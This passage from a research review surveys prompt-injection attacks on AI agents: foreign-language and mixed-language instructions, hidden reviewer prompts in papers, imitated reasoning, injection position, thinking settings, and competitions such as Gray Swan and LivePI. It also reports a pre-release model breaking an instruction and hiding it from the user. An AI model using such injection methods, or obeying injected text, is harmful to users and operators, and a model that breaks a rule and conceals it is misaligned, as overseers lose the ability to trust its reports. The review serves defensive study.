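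A model's size is also a poor guide to its decoding ability. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, decoded some ciphers much better than the larger GPT-4o. Most models scored near zero on the harder ciphers, but that result is too old to establish what current models can't read.

However, a more capable model may also be better at recognising an attack. The most recent evidence comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), which took 43 real attacks hidden on GitHub and replayed them in November 2026 against five current models with simulated tools. Most of the attacks were plain sentences in HTML comments, so the models could read them without decoding anything. Four models never complied, while the smallest obeyed eight of the 43 attacks (19%). In 24 runs, Claude Sonnet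 did the legitimate task and pointed out the injection.

The four perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of the raw runs and Claude Opus in 22. An empty reply doesn't show that a model recognised anything. Even 43 genuine refusals out of 43 would be consistent with a true failure rate of several per cent.

Other comparisons show only a weak link between capability and resistance. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a test of difficult science questions and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31) that was not statistically significant. Stronger models did resist better within the Claude family, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores and attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Yu and colleagues found that attack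 success against Qwen models rose from 37.1% at 3 billion parameters to 47.0% at 7 billion, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. They say only that size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, and they name training as one plausible cause.

Capability mainly determines whether a model can read a disguised instruction, while training probably has more influence on whether it obeys. The worst combination is strong decoding ability and little training on attacks. Giving a model a code tool can create this combination, because the tool immediately improves decoding without changing the model's training.

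Small models seem more vulnerable to instructions that need no decoding. Khodayari and colleagues found that turning web pages into plain text increased the risk most for weaker models, while stronger ones made better use of the clues in a page's markup. But *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* notes that a fast, small model is the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue in a project, and anyone can open an issue in a public project.

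## Whether changing or mixing languages helps an injection

Most models learn many languages in training, so they can read an instruction in French or Japanese without the decoding that Base64 or invisible characters require. Attackers can use other languages in three ways.

The simplest method is to write the whole instruction in another language. This might get past a filter or safety training based on English attacks, or a person who checks the source but can't read that language.

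An attacker can also switch languages partway through the instruction, so a filter that looks for known phrases may find only fragments of them.

An attacker can also leave the instruction in English and surround it with irrelevant text in other languages. This targets a language detector, a program that guesses a text's language so that a scanner can choose which rules to apply.

### Understood but not recognised

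Injections in languages other than English are a concern because filters and safety training rely mostly on English text, and so should be worse at recognising them. Models can still follow instructions in many languages, so a model may obey a foreign-language injection that neither it nor the filter recognises as an attack.

Changing or mixing languages helps an injection only if it weakens the filter's ability to recognize the instruction more than the model's ability to understand it. In a language the model barely knows, the filter may miss the instruction, but the model may also fail to follow it.

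The argument became popular because of jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something the model should refuse. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. According to *Minionese* (2026), another early study found that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in such languages as in high-resource ones.

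That gap has since largely closed in the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the second study's test in ten languages on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe answers in high- and low-resource languages differed by at most one percentage point.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that some open models still refuse fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages. Their internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the failure lay in turning that distinction into a refusal.

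Jailbreak results may not carry over to injections. A request for a bomb recipe is suspicious in any language, but a request to forward an email is wrong only if it comes from someone without the authority to make it. A model that has learned to refuse requests for bomb recipes in Swahili may still obey an injected Swahili instruction to forward an email.

### Filters outside English

Several evaluations support the claim that filters, at least small ones, work less well outside English. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compared a new jailbreak detector with 14 others. Detectors built on GPT and Claude models worked about equally well in every language, while most of the rest did well in English but much worse in low-resource languages.

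Some reported drops are hard to interpret. In *SEALGuard* (2025), the open safety filter LlamaGuard 8B stopped 58.78% of unsafe English prompts but only 41.02% of jailbreak prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. The second set differed in both jailbreak wording and language, and either could have caused the drop.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolated the effect of language more carefully. They tested 19 filters that judge an agent's next tool call, using 1,220 steps from existing agent tests. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the tool outputs and proposed action unchanged, so the correct verdict stayed the same.

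Translating the request from English significantly increased missed attacks only for filters with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst affected caught 54% of unsafe steps when the request was in English, and 7.4 percentage points fewer when it was in Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead, by up to 5 percentage points. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

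Changing the language barely affected the strongest filters. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request, so on this test it apparently judged from the rest of the record.

An attacker doesn't normally choose the user's language, so these results are more about weaker protection for some users than about disguise. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested non-English injections directly. They machine-translated documents and hostile instructions from English into Bangla and gave the English and Bangla versions to seven small open models. When their filter flagged a document, it added a warning to the model's instructions but left the document in place.

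| Attack success rate | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| English, average of seven models | 31.1% | 21.2% |
| Bangla, average of seven models | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| English, Qwen3.5-9B only | 41.1% | 10.7% |
| Bangla, Qwen3.5-9B only | 45.0% | 32.7% |

On average the filter helped less in Bangla, but an attacker would still have gained nothing by switching to it, because the models obeyed Bangla instructions less often even without the filter. The argument did hold for Qwen3.5-9B. It obeyed both languages about equally without the filter, and with the filter on, Bangla attacks worked three times as often as English ones. However, with the filter on, this model both resisted the attack and completed the user's task only 2% of the time, so it may have resisted many of the English attacks by failing to do much at all.

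Equal performance across languages can also mislead. One English-only detector in the same study scored almost perfectly on parity between the two languages because it flagged every document as an attack.

### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers

In June 2025, readers discovered that some papers on the preprint site arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025) tested whether the language of such instructions changes their effect.

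The researchers took 484 papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and tested five versions of each. One was the original, and the other four had an instruction in white text at the bottom of the first page telling the reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. Each of the four used a different language: English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. No real author would ask for a rejection, but doing so makes the effect easy to measure. Llama 3, an open model running on a laptop, then scored each version out of ten and chose one of six decisions, from strong reject to strong accept.

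| Language of the instruction | Mean change in score | Papers given a harsher decision | Papers moved from acceptance to strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 0% |

The Arabic instruction still changed 37% of the decisions, but almost as many became more lenient as became harsher. The extra text apparently disturbed the model's judgement without consistently pushing it in either direction.

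This experiment had no filter, so it tested only whether the model could read the instruction and would obey it. Translation weakened the attack in all three languages. Theocharopoulos and colleagues think this is probably because models follow instructions less reliably outside English. They didn't separately test whether Llama 3 could read the Arabic sentence, so a poor machine translation or a fault in extracting right-to-left text from the PDF could also explain the result. Giving the model only the first 6,000 characters of each paper can't be the main reason, since the English instruction was in the same place and nearly always worked.

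The study used one older model, one instruction and one run per version, and its English result doesn't hold for every model. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real hidden prompts on GPT-4o five times. The model mentioned weaknesses despite the instruction not to, and it rated the paper highly with or without the prompt.

The best language for an attacker also depends on the model. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, asked two open models to judge whether passages were relevant to a search query, and inserted instructions in eight languages. Without an injection, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted 22% of irrelevant passages. An English instruction raised this to 69% and a Russian one to 38%, while the other six languages left it between 18% and 28%. With Qwen3-32B, Russian worked better than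 English. The rate rose from 26% without an injection to 62% with Russian, 54% with English and 31% with Irish.

Vo and colleagues then used a language model as a filter to find and remove the instructions before judging. In all eight languages, error rates fell to 19–25% for GPT-OSS and 28–30% for Qwen, close to the rates without an attack. This seriously weakens the argument that models understand foreign instructions that filters miss, because a capable multilingual model used as a filter can recognise attacks in the same languages the agent can read. However, the filter sometimes deleted legitimate text.

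### Thin evidence on agents

The AI reviewers and relevance judges only had to give a verdict, whereas an agent has to carry out an instruction with tools. Very few studies have tested whether translating the instruction affects whether the agent carries it out.

The most direct evidence is an appendix to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The researchers took English injections that an automated attack had developed to make Gemini 2.0 email a user's passport number to an attacker, and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of them, especially the strongest, but some of the weaker ones succeeded more often, most of all in Chinese.

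Part of this pattern might appear even if language made no difference. The automated attack had selected wordings that worked well in English, so almost any change was likely to weaken the best ones, while the weak ones had more room to improve. The appendix says the test was not a systematic study, and Gemini 2.0 is now several generations old.

The same paper suggests a weakness unrelated to English training data. One defence inserts markers at regular intervals in untrusted text, which seems to work mainly by breaking up the words of an instruction. The researchers expect it to work less well in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word, but they didn't test this.

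*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also included injections in its tests of agents in languages other than English. The agents passed about 37% of the tests, 3 percentage points fewer than in English. In English and the other languages, they often treated injections as ordinary text and ignored them. Sometimes they noticed an injection and followed or refused it, and the testers found no clear pattern. Language also had little effect on how agents handled direct requests for harmful tasks. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% in English on a measure of how fully it carried out such tasks, and between 44.5% and 47.9% in French, Hindi and Telugu.

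Agents are also less competent outside English, which can make an injection fail. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) found that seven agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower on ordinary tasks in ten other languages, and that larger models didn't close the gap. *BabelArena* (2026), which covers 23 languages, found that tool-use errors and errors in the order of steps made up a larger share of failures in lower-resource languages. An injected instruction to find a file and email it to a stranger also requires using tools correctly and in the right order. But these benchmarks translate much more than a single instruction, so they may overstate how much translating only the injected instruction would hurt an attack.

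On real websites, most attackers seem to use English. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pages with injections, most of them first seen on live sites. About 89% of the injections included English, and only 2.5% used more than one language. In 24.4% of cases the injection and the page had no language in common, usually because an English instruction had been put on a page in another language. This mismatch doesn't reliably protect the agent. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), English injections placed in documents in 20 other languages had success rates from 0% to over 99%, depending on the model and the attack.

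The share of real-world injections written in English may be lower than 89%. Chen and colleagues found their candidate pages with a classifier and 25 text patterns, and if those tools detect English attacks best, they will have missed some attacks in other languages.

### Switching languages midway

The evidence on mixed-language instructions comes mainly from jailbreaks. *MrGuard* (2025) tested filters on harmful prompts that switched between languages, and on harmful questions placed among harmless ones in lower-resource languages. Filters that reasoned about a prompt before classifying it did better on both. Earlier work found that these prompts made models more likely to give harmful answers, but we can't infer from this whether an agent would obey a mixed-language instruction in a web page.

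Mixing languages also makes ordinary work harder for an agent. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents completed 68% of tasks when all the tool descriptions were in English and 55% when they were in five languages. Most of the drop came from adding the second language. An attacker who mixes languages could therefore make an injection harder for the agent to follow without making it much harder to detect for a filter that handles both languages.

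### Foreign filler in a phishing email

The only reported attack here that used foreign text as filler targeted a security scanner. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice that was emailed on September 6, 2025, and analysed by the email security company StrongestLayer. A hidden part of the email contained irrelevant comments in several languages and an instruction for any language model reading it to classify the email as harmless.

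The email also carried an attachment that exploited a Windows flaw patched in 2022. If the exploit worked, it downloaded a second file containing another prompt injection. An AI scanner that followed the first instruction might have let the email through, but the attack on the computer didn't depend on a language model.

StrongestLayer thinks the foreign-language comments were probably there to confuse scanners that use language detection. That is a guess about the attacker's intention, and the company sells protection against such emails. SC Media reports no case in which the email fooled a scanner. Even if a scanner had let it through, the comments might not have been the reason, because the email also contained a direct instruction to the scanner. To find out whether the comments helped, someone would have to run the email through the same scanner with and without them.

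## How injected text enters an agent's reasoning

Attackers can also make text look like the agent's own thinking, hoping that the agent will trust it more than it would a stranger's email. This is one of three things that people call injecting text into a model's reasoning. The three need different safeguards, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

### Imitated thoughts, adopted instructions and trusted notes

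Suppose the user asks the mail assistant only to summarize the day's email, and the shop asks readers of its newsletter to look up its holiday opening hours.

The shop could use imitated reasoning, wording the newsletter like the assistant's notes to itself, as if the assistant had already decided to look up the hours. The words are still tool output, and a filter can inspect them with the rest of the email.

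The assistant could also adopt an instruction that the shop has worded normally. It reads the request and then lists the opening hours among its tasks in its real reasoning trace. The trace now contains the shop's instruction in the model's own words. A filter that inspects only tool output could have caught the instruction when it arrived from the shop, but it does not inspect the trace.

The errand could also persist as a trusted note if the assistant saves a reminder that the user wants the shop's opening hours, or hands another agent a plan that includes looking them up. An agent that reads the reminder a week later no longer sees the newsletter, so nothing shows that the idea came from the shop and not from the user. Text that is only made to look like a saved note is closer to imitated reasoning. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested fake notes and fake thoughts together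 in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*.

Injected text that imitates the model's reasoning is disguised by the imitation. Adopting or saving an instruction adds no disguise and may even remove one. If the model decodes an encoded instruction and restates it in ordinary words in its trace or notes, a filter that reads them should recognise the instruction more easily. But the restatement also loses the evidence that an outsider wrote the original.

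### How a model recognises its own thoughts

Models don't seem to rely much on the labels in their input to tell which text is their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues used a probe of a model's internal activations to measure how strongly text registered as the model's own reasoning. For the reasoning in a harmless conversation about gardening, the figure was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% with labels presenting the whole conversation as the user's words. The model apparently recognised reasoning by its style.

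Their tests of imitated reasoning fit this explanation. Rewording the imitated reasoning to keep the argument but not the style removed most of its effect. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, so the models probably weren't examining the argument.

Illendula and colleagues tested newer and mostly larger open models and found that labels strongly affected some and barely affected another. In their agent tests, imitated reasoning succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the form of the text. The tests can't fully separate the effect of the imitated reasoning's style from that of its content, but the range of success rates suggests that results from one model are a weak guide to results from another.

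Ye and colleagues argue that if a model can't tell whose reasoning it is reading, training it to be suspicious of any text that resembles reasoning would make it distrust its own thoughts too. The model would then act on its conclusions less reliably, and its reasoning trace would explain its behavior less well. Ye and colleagues would prefer models that track where text came from, but they leave open how to build them.

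### How an agent carries an instruction forward

Many agents alternate between written thoughts and tool calls, a pattern called ReAct. This lets an instruction outlast the step in which the agent read it. The mail assistant fetches the messages, reads the newsletter and notes that it should look up the shop's opening hours after it finishes with the colleague's email. It opens the colleague's attachment, a harmless agenda, and then searches the web for the shop. Several thoughts and tool outputs now separate the search from the newsletter, and the immediate reason for the search is the assistant's own plan.

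Plans like this affect what models do. According to Illendula and colleagues' summary, Hao, Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) that the text of a trace influences the model's final output.

A model that is good at rejecting instructions in its input may be worse at rejecting them in its reasoning trace. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested this by inserting harmful text into models' thinking while the user asked a harmless question. The smallest model in each family resisted best, but when the attack was in the input instead, the larger models in one family resisted better.

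An outsider can't normally write directly into a trace, so the experiment shows what could happen once text is there, not how often text gets there. The paper points out that text could enter when a model searches the web or runs code while it is still thinking, as some models do. Developers once had a more direct route, because they could write the beginning of a Claude model's reply and let the model continue it. Anthropic withdrew this option with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, calling it a significant avenue for misuse in earlier models.

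There is less evidence on trusted notes. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, check a draft of the safety assessment against internal records. The review found that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass those agents' claims on to the user without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study such settings. A claim that an attacker planted with one agent could reach the user the same way, though the finding itself wasn't about attacks.

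### Where in a task the injection appears

An instruction that the agent reads early has more steps in which to take effect. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether an instruction's position affects the attack's success, using 20 simulated office tasks. Each task was designed around a sequence of three tools, such as searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. Rashidi added a hostile instruction to the output of one tool at a time and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a later tool call that would change or send something. The study's four parts totaled 460 runs.

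These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Position of the injected tool output | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that obeyed it | Success rate | Success rate among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the instruction multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. Most of the decline comes from the agent reaching the instruction less often. It could often answer after one tool call, so it never saw the second output. If it had reached position 2 as often as position 1 and obeyed at the same 57% rate, the success rate there would have been 51% instead of 20%. Positions 4 and 5 were outside the planned sequence. In five combinations of task and position, a programming error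 also kept the instruction out of the tool output, and Rashidi counts these as not reached.

The file tasks support this interpretation. An agent has to find a file before it can read it, so it usually reaches the second tool. Instructions in the second tool's output succeeded in three of the four file tasks, but in only one of the other 16 tasks.

Rashidi suggests that an injection's position also affects whether the agent obeys it. By the third step, the agent has read two harmless outputs and is already working on the user's task, so a new instruction may seem irrelevant. This is plausible, but the evidence is 12 successes in 18 encounters at position 1 and 2 in 7 at position 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Rashidi also notes that the runs that reach position 3 may involve different kinds of task.

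The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on much longer tasks, with 41,824 runs under attack. It also found associations with run length, but it presents them as a reason for controlled experiments, not as evidence that length causes the difference.

Rashidi proposes saving effort by checking only the first tool output, or the first two if the task involves files, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks came from the first output. But that share depends on how short the tasks were, and attackers could adapt to the check. If an agent chained dozens of tool calls, the check would also miss most of what it read.

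Rashidi also varied the framing of the instruction, always placing it in the first tool output. GPT-4o-mini followed it 15 times out of 20 when it was framed as a new role for the model, 12 as a claim of authority, 11 as a helpful suggestion, and 5 as a plain request. Rashidi compared each version only with the claim of authority and found no significant difference, though the plain request came close (p = 0.054). Comparing the new role directly with the plain request gives a p-value of about 0.004, so framing probably did matter for this model. A filter that looks only for commanding language would miss the helpful suggestions, which worked almost as often as the claims of authority.

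The agent's turn limit made no clear difference. With limits of three, five and seven turns, instructions in the first output succeeded 60%, 60% and 65% of the time, and the rates for the second and third outputs didn't change. The agents usually finished before they reached the limit, so this is weak evidence about longer jobs.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the injected instruction in 100 attacked runs, but often it never saw it. When the instruction was in the first tool output, the model called no tools in 9 of 20 runs, so it can't have read the instruction. It resisted in the other 11, but resisting in 11 of 11 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate above 20%.

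### Whether thinking makes a model safer

Many models have a setting, usually called thinking, that turns an extended reasoning trace on or off. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) explains that researchers expected thinking to help because a model that reasons before answering has a chance to notice that an injected instruction conflicts with the task and reject it.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found support for this in small open models. They gave each model a main task and some data containing an unrelated instruction, and controlled how long it thought by cutting it off or prompting it to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the unrelated instructions after 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% after 16,000. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions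 in the data. Longer thinking may help less if the prompt doesn't include that rule.

The organisers of the Gray Swan competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, tested Kimi K2 as an agent with and without thinking. They used 2,449 attacks selected from those that had succeeded against at least one model. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. That gap is unlikely to be chance, and it may understate the benefit of thinking, because some of the attacks came from people who had been attacking the thinking version. But this is only one model, and its two versions may differ in other ways.

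Anthropic publishes both settings in its system cards, the documents that report its tests of new models. The card for Claude Opus 5 includes three tests with adaptive attackers, each without additional safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking, then without:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% / 0.41% | 7.03% / 17.44% | 0.31% / 0.29% |
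| Computer use | 0.54% / 0.39% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 2.25% / 6.04% |
| Browsing | 3.70% / 4.30% | 31.5% / 17.8% | 0.93% / 1.01% |

Attacks succeeded more often with thinking than without it in five of the nine comparisons and less often in four. Several of the differences are tiny, such as Sonnet 5's in browsing, which is about one attempt in 1,290. Among the large differences, thinking cut the success rate by more than half for Opus 4.8 in coding and for Sonnet 5 in computer use, but raised it by about three quarters for Opus 4.8 in browsing.

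The results in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 are just as mixed. On one outside benchmark, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success when the model used thinking and 14.8% when it didn't. Anthropic wrote that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, and that its other tests of Opus 4.6 showed no such reversal. It couldn't investigate further because it had no access to the benchmark's scenarios or the model's responses. But thinking didn't always help earlier models either. In the same card's computer-use test, a single attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time with thinking and 19.0% without.

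Thinking doesn't reliably make a model safer from injections, and the choice of model usually matters more. With thinking on, the attack success rate in coding was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5. These comparisons don't separate disguised instructions from plain ones. Thinking could help an attacker who encodes instructions, because the model can use it to decode them.

### What a trace shows an observer

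A trace can help explain why an attack failed. Rashidi's counts can't distinguish a model that recognised an instruction as hostile from one that overlooked it while working on something else. Final answers often don't show which happened either, since explicit refusals were rare in *INFUSE*.

A trace can also reveal misconduct missing from the answer. In one case with no attacker, a near-final version of Opus 5 used a command to fetch a website despite clear instructions not to do so that way. In its trace, the model mentioned the rule and then argued that it didn't apply. It didn't tell the user, so someone who read only the answer would have missed the violation.

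Injected text in a trace doesn't prove that the attack worked. Wu and colleagues checked whether malicious content appeared anywhere in the trace, regardless of the final answer. For one model with 14 billion parameters, the share of traces containing it rose from about 10% after 100 tokens of thinking to more than 80% after 16,000, even though final answers looked safer with longer thinking.

Longer traces are more likely to contain such content partly because each token adds another chance for it to appear, just as each repeated attack adds another chance of success. If each token has a 0.01% chance of introducing it, it will appear in about 1% of traces with 100 tokens and 80% of those with 16,000. But a model that repeats an instruction in order to reject it could count as a failure by this measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants.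 An attacker who wants a secret may only need to read it in the trace, but one who wants an email sent needs the agent to act. This distinction matters less if the model can call tools while it reasons, because it may carry out an instruction before rejecting it in its final answer.

A model's reasoning trace also does not always match its final action. In a review of about one and a half million training episodes of Opus 5, Anthropic found a case where the model had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. The model settled on 0.85 several times in its trace, but answered 0.82 without explanation.

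Users rarely see raw traces, which Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complicated to monitor easily. Illendula and colleagues found that an agent's final answer often doesn't mention imitated reasoning the agent has read. They recommend that security filters inspect the trace as well as the answer. In their test of whether models would reveal protected customer records, about a fifth of the 629 leaks appeared only in the trace, so an attacker would need access to the trace to see them.

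Unusual text in a trace is weak evidence of an attack, because reasoning models sometimes mix languages on their own. DeepSeek reported this in its R1 model in January 2025, and pre-release testers of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 also reported occasional unexpected language switches. The training review of Opus 5 found stray words or characters in foreign scripts inside otherwise coherent reasoning, while Mythos 5 had drifted into dense, hard-to-read notation. A monitor that treated every foreign word in a trace as a sign of injection would raise false alarms on ordinary work.

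## What benchmarks and competitions have measured

The experiments on invisible characters, translation and imitated reasoning each isolated one kind of disguise, usually on a few models. Benchmarks and competitions run many kinds of attack against whole agents and count how many succeed. They are therefore much more useful for comparing models than for comparing disguises, and most either contain no disguised text or don't report results for it separately.

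### From fixed attacks to live accounts

*InjecAgent* (2024) was one of the first tests of indirect injection on agents with tools. It used a fixed set of attack templates, and a GPT-4 agent followed the injected instructions 24% of the time. *AgentDojo*, from the same year, gave agents realistic tasks in four simulated environments that changed as the agents acted. Both are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic reports that Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks, meaning they do so well that their scores no longer distinguish between models.

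Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Pays the Price?* that a single success rate doesn't show whom an attack harmed or whether the user could have noticed. Their benchmark, StakeBench, contains 264 attacks on agents that shop in a working test store. In the indirect attacks, the attacker can write only where a real customer or seller could, such as in a product review. Wang and colleagues sort the attacks by whether they harm the user, a seller or the store. If a fake review persuades an agent to buy a decent product, the user may be happy, but a competing seller has lost a sale.

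Indirect injections against two web agents, each tested with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks on the user worked about half the time and mostly left the original task intact, so a user who checked only whether the agent had done the shopping would have missed them.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) used real services instead of simulated ones. The researchers ran OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's own files and accounts, on a server with a Gmail inbox, three chat services and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited test balance. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models. An attack counted as a success if the injected text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged success from the record of the run. The researchers also checked for evidence of the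 goal, such as a sent email or a transfer, where it left any.

| Where the instruction arrived | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local files | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
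| Public tutorial posts | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The first row probably reflects OpenClaw's design more than differences between the models. OpenClaw passed group messages to the model in the user role but gave tool output its own role, so any stranger in the group could look like the user. Group messages accounted for 15 of Opus 4.6's 18 failures. Without group messages, its failure rate would have been 1.9% instead of 10.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have fallen only from 29.6% to 22.7%.

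None of LivePI's 12 attack techniques encodes the instruction or changes its language. Most present it as routine business, such as the last item on a checklist or something reviewers have already approved. Readable text with a plausible pretext was enough to produce these rates, but LivePI didn't test whether obfuscating the instruction would have raised or lowered them.

### The Gray Swan competition

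The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is more useful for that question, because participants could try any approach, including encodings and other languages. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models from nine companies, and 8,648 of them succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or online shopping, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of the published rates. Each participant saw the models under random names, so nobody could pick a target by reputation.

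The organisers judged each attack with up to two checks. A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool call with the one the attacker wanted. A language model then read the agent's visible response and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the response kept the injection and the harmful action hidden. Every score had to exceed 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the language model. The judging model didn't see the injected text or the agent's reasoning.

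Attackers succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Attackers eventually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario used to test those models, but they beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of successful attacks.

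Requiring concealment lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its response. For Opus 4.5, 24% passed, so its 0.5% rate corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant when the main concern is preventing an action such as sending money to a stranger, since disclosing the transfer afterwards doesn't recover the money.

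Success rates also varied by type of task. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.13% on agents operating a computer and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, more closely resembled the models' safety training data.

### How disguises compared with other strategies

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. Success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%, and these are the strategies closest to the question of disguise, with the least successful one for comparison:

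| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake formatting that suggests a new speaker or section | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Fake messages from the user or the assistant | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Fake tool output | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Encoded or hidden text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Instruction placed inside legitimate content | 103,305 | 3.4% |
| Other languages or mixed languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |
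| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |

The table doesn't provide enough evidence to conclude that imitating an agent's reasoning works best, that encoding makes little difference or that changing the language backfires.

The rows overlap because attempts used four strategies on average. An attack that combined hidden text with fake formatting, for example, counts in both rows. A strategy's rate may therefore be due to the strategies people usually combined it with.

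Language models also produced the categories. Gemini 3 Flash described the strategies in each submitted attack, software grouped more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and Gemini 3 Pro reduced these to a short list that the researchers inspected by hand. The category for encoded or hidden text combines encodings, invisible characters and page styling, which put very different demands on a model. The rates for these techniques could therefore differ widely from the combined rate of 3.4%.

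I think a bigger problem is that participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. The most vulnerable model's success rate was 17 times that of the least vulnerable, whereas the best strategy's was less than three times that of the worst. If two strategies worked equally well, but people used one only on agents with tools and the other only on coding agents, they would score 4.8% and 2.5% respectively, going by the averages for those settings. That gap covers most of the range in the table.

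The success rate for other languages is based on about 29 successes, and only 0.6% of all attempts used this strategy. If those attempts were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 1.3% and 2.7%, still below the overall 3.2%. But they weren't independent, because the 50 most active participants made about 88% of all attempts, and one person repeatedly trying an unpromising idea could have lowered the rate. The result is consistent with the evidence that translation usually weakens an injection.

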